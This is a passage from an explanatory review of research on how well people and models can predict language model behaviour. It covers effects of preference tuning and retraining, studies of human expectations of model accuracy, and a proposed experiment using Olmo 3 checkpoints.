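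Training of this kind makes a model easier to predict for someone who can't see the context, because the context no longer changes the answer. But the training data favored only one side, while developers of ordinary assistants also train them to follow instructions. All the models could adopt either side when the experiment began, including GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had already trained as an assistant. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided tuning can make a model ignore context, but not that ordinary preference tuning does. If a model does follow context, a forecaster who can't see it has the same problem as one who doesn't know how a question is worded.

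### Updating the model

Forecasts based on old samples can fail when the developer retrains the model. Two DeepSeek models with the same base, for example, had different favorite answers in about four in ten of Parikh's one-word categories. Even training a model to describe itself can change its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behavior. The models got better at the specific kind of prediction they had practiced, but the training also changed their behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

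Binder and colleagues had more success with predictions about single answers. They changed a model's behavior by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, and its predictions about itself followed the new behavior without further training in self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the difference arises because a model may compute something close to its answer when it reads a particular prompt, but no single computation contains its average behavior over many situations. An outsider's predictions from old records do not update automatically for either single answers or average behavior.

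### People as forecasters

Most people who use a language model predict its behavior from a few things they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people judge where else a model will succeed after seeing it get one question right or wrong. These judgments were consistent enough for a program to predict, but the models' performance did not always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on questions the models got wrong.

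Zhou and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models suggests one reason tuned models can be hard to anticipate. People expect a model to fail on questions they find difficult, which is a useful rule because accuracy did fall as difficulty rose. But the tuned models' successes and failures matched human ideas of difficulty less closely than the base models' did. The researchers describe a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". Early models' failures at addition were easy to anticipate because the models were so bad at it that nobody relied on them for it.

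Tuning also changed how the models failed. The base models often wrote something that was clearly not an answer, while the tuned models more often gave a plausible wrong one. In a separate study, people often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they knew were difficult. The tuned models were thus steadier when questions were reworded, but their failures were harder for people to anticipate. This evidence covers the correctness of answers from models released between 2020 and 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on easy questions.

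People can also misjudge a model's choices in games. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played a guessing game against two early models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2. Each of the three players picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose 0. Both models chose 50. A player who chose 0 because they expected perfect reasoning would have been wrong about both models but still won, since the target would have been about 22. Winning against a model is therefore weak evidence that someone predicted it correctly.

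*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is a much larger comparison of base and tuned models, but it tests how well models predict people, not how well people predict models. The study used 120 pairs of models to predict more than 10,000 human decisions in games with several rounds. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons, while tuned models did better in one-round games.

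No study appears to have measured how accurately outsiders predict a model's choices on new prompts before and after preference tuning. The developers of Olmo 3 released versions from each stage of training, which could be used for such a test. Researchers could give people and other models the same number of sample answers from each version, then ask them to predict its choices on multiple-choice prompts they had not seen. Sampling each version on the new prompts would also show its modal share, which is the highest accuracy any forecaster could reach. If preference tuning raised the modal share but not the forecasters' accuracy, it would have made the model more repeatable but no easier to anticipate in new situations.
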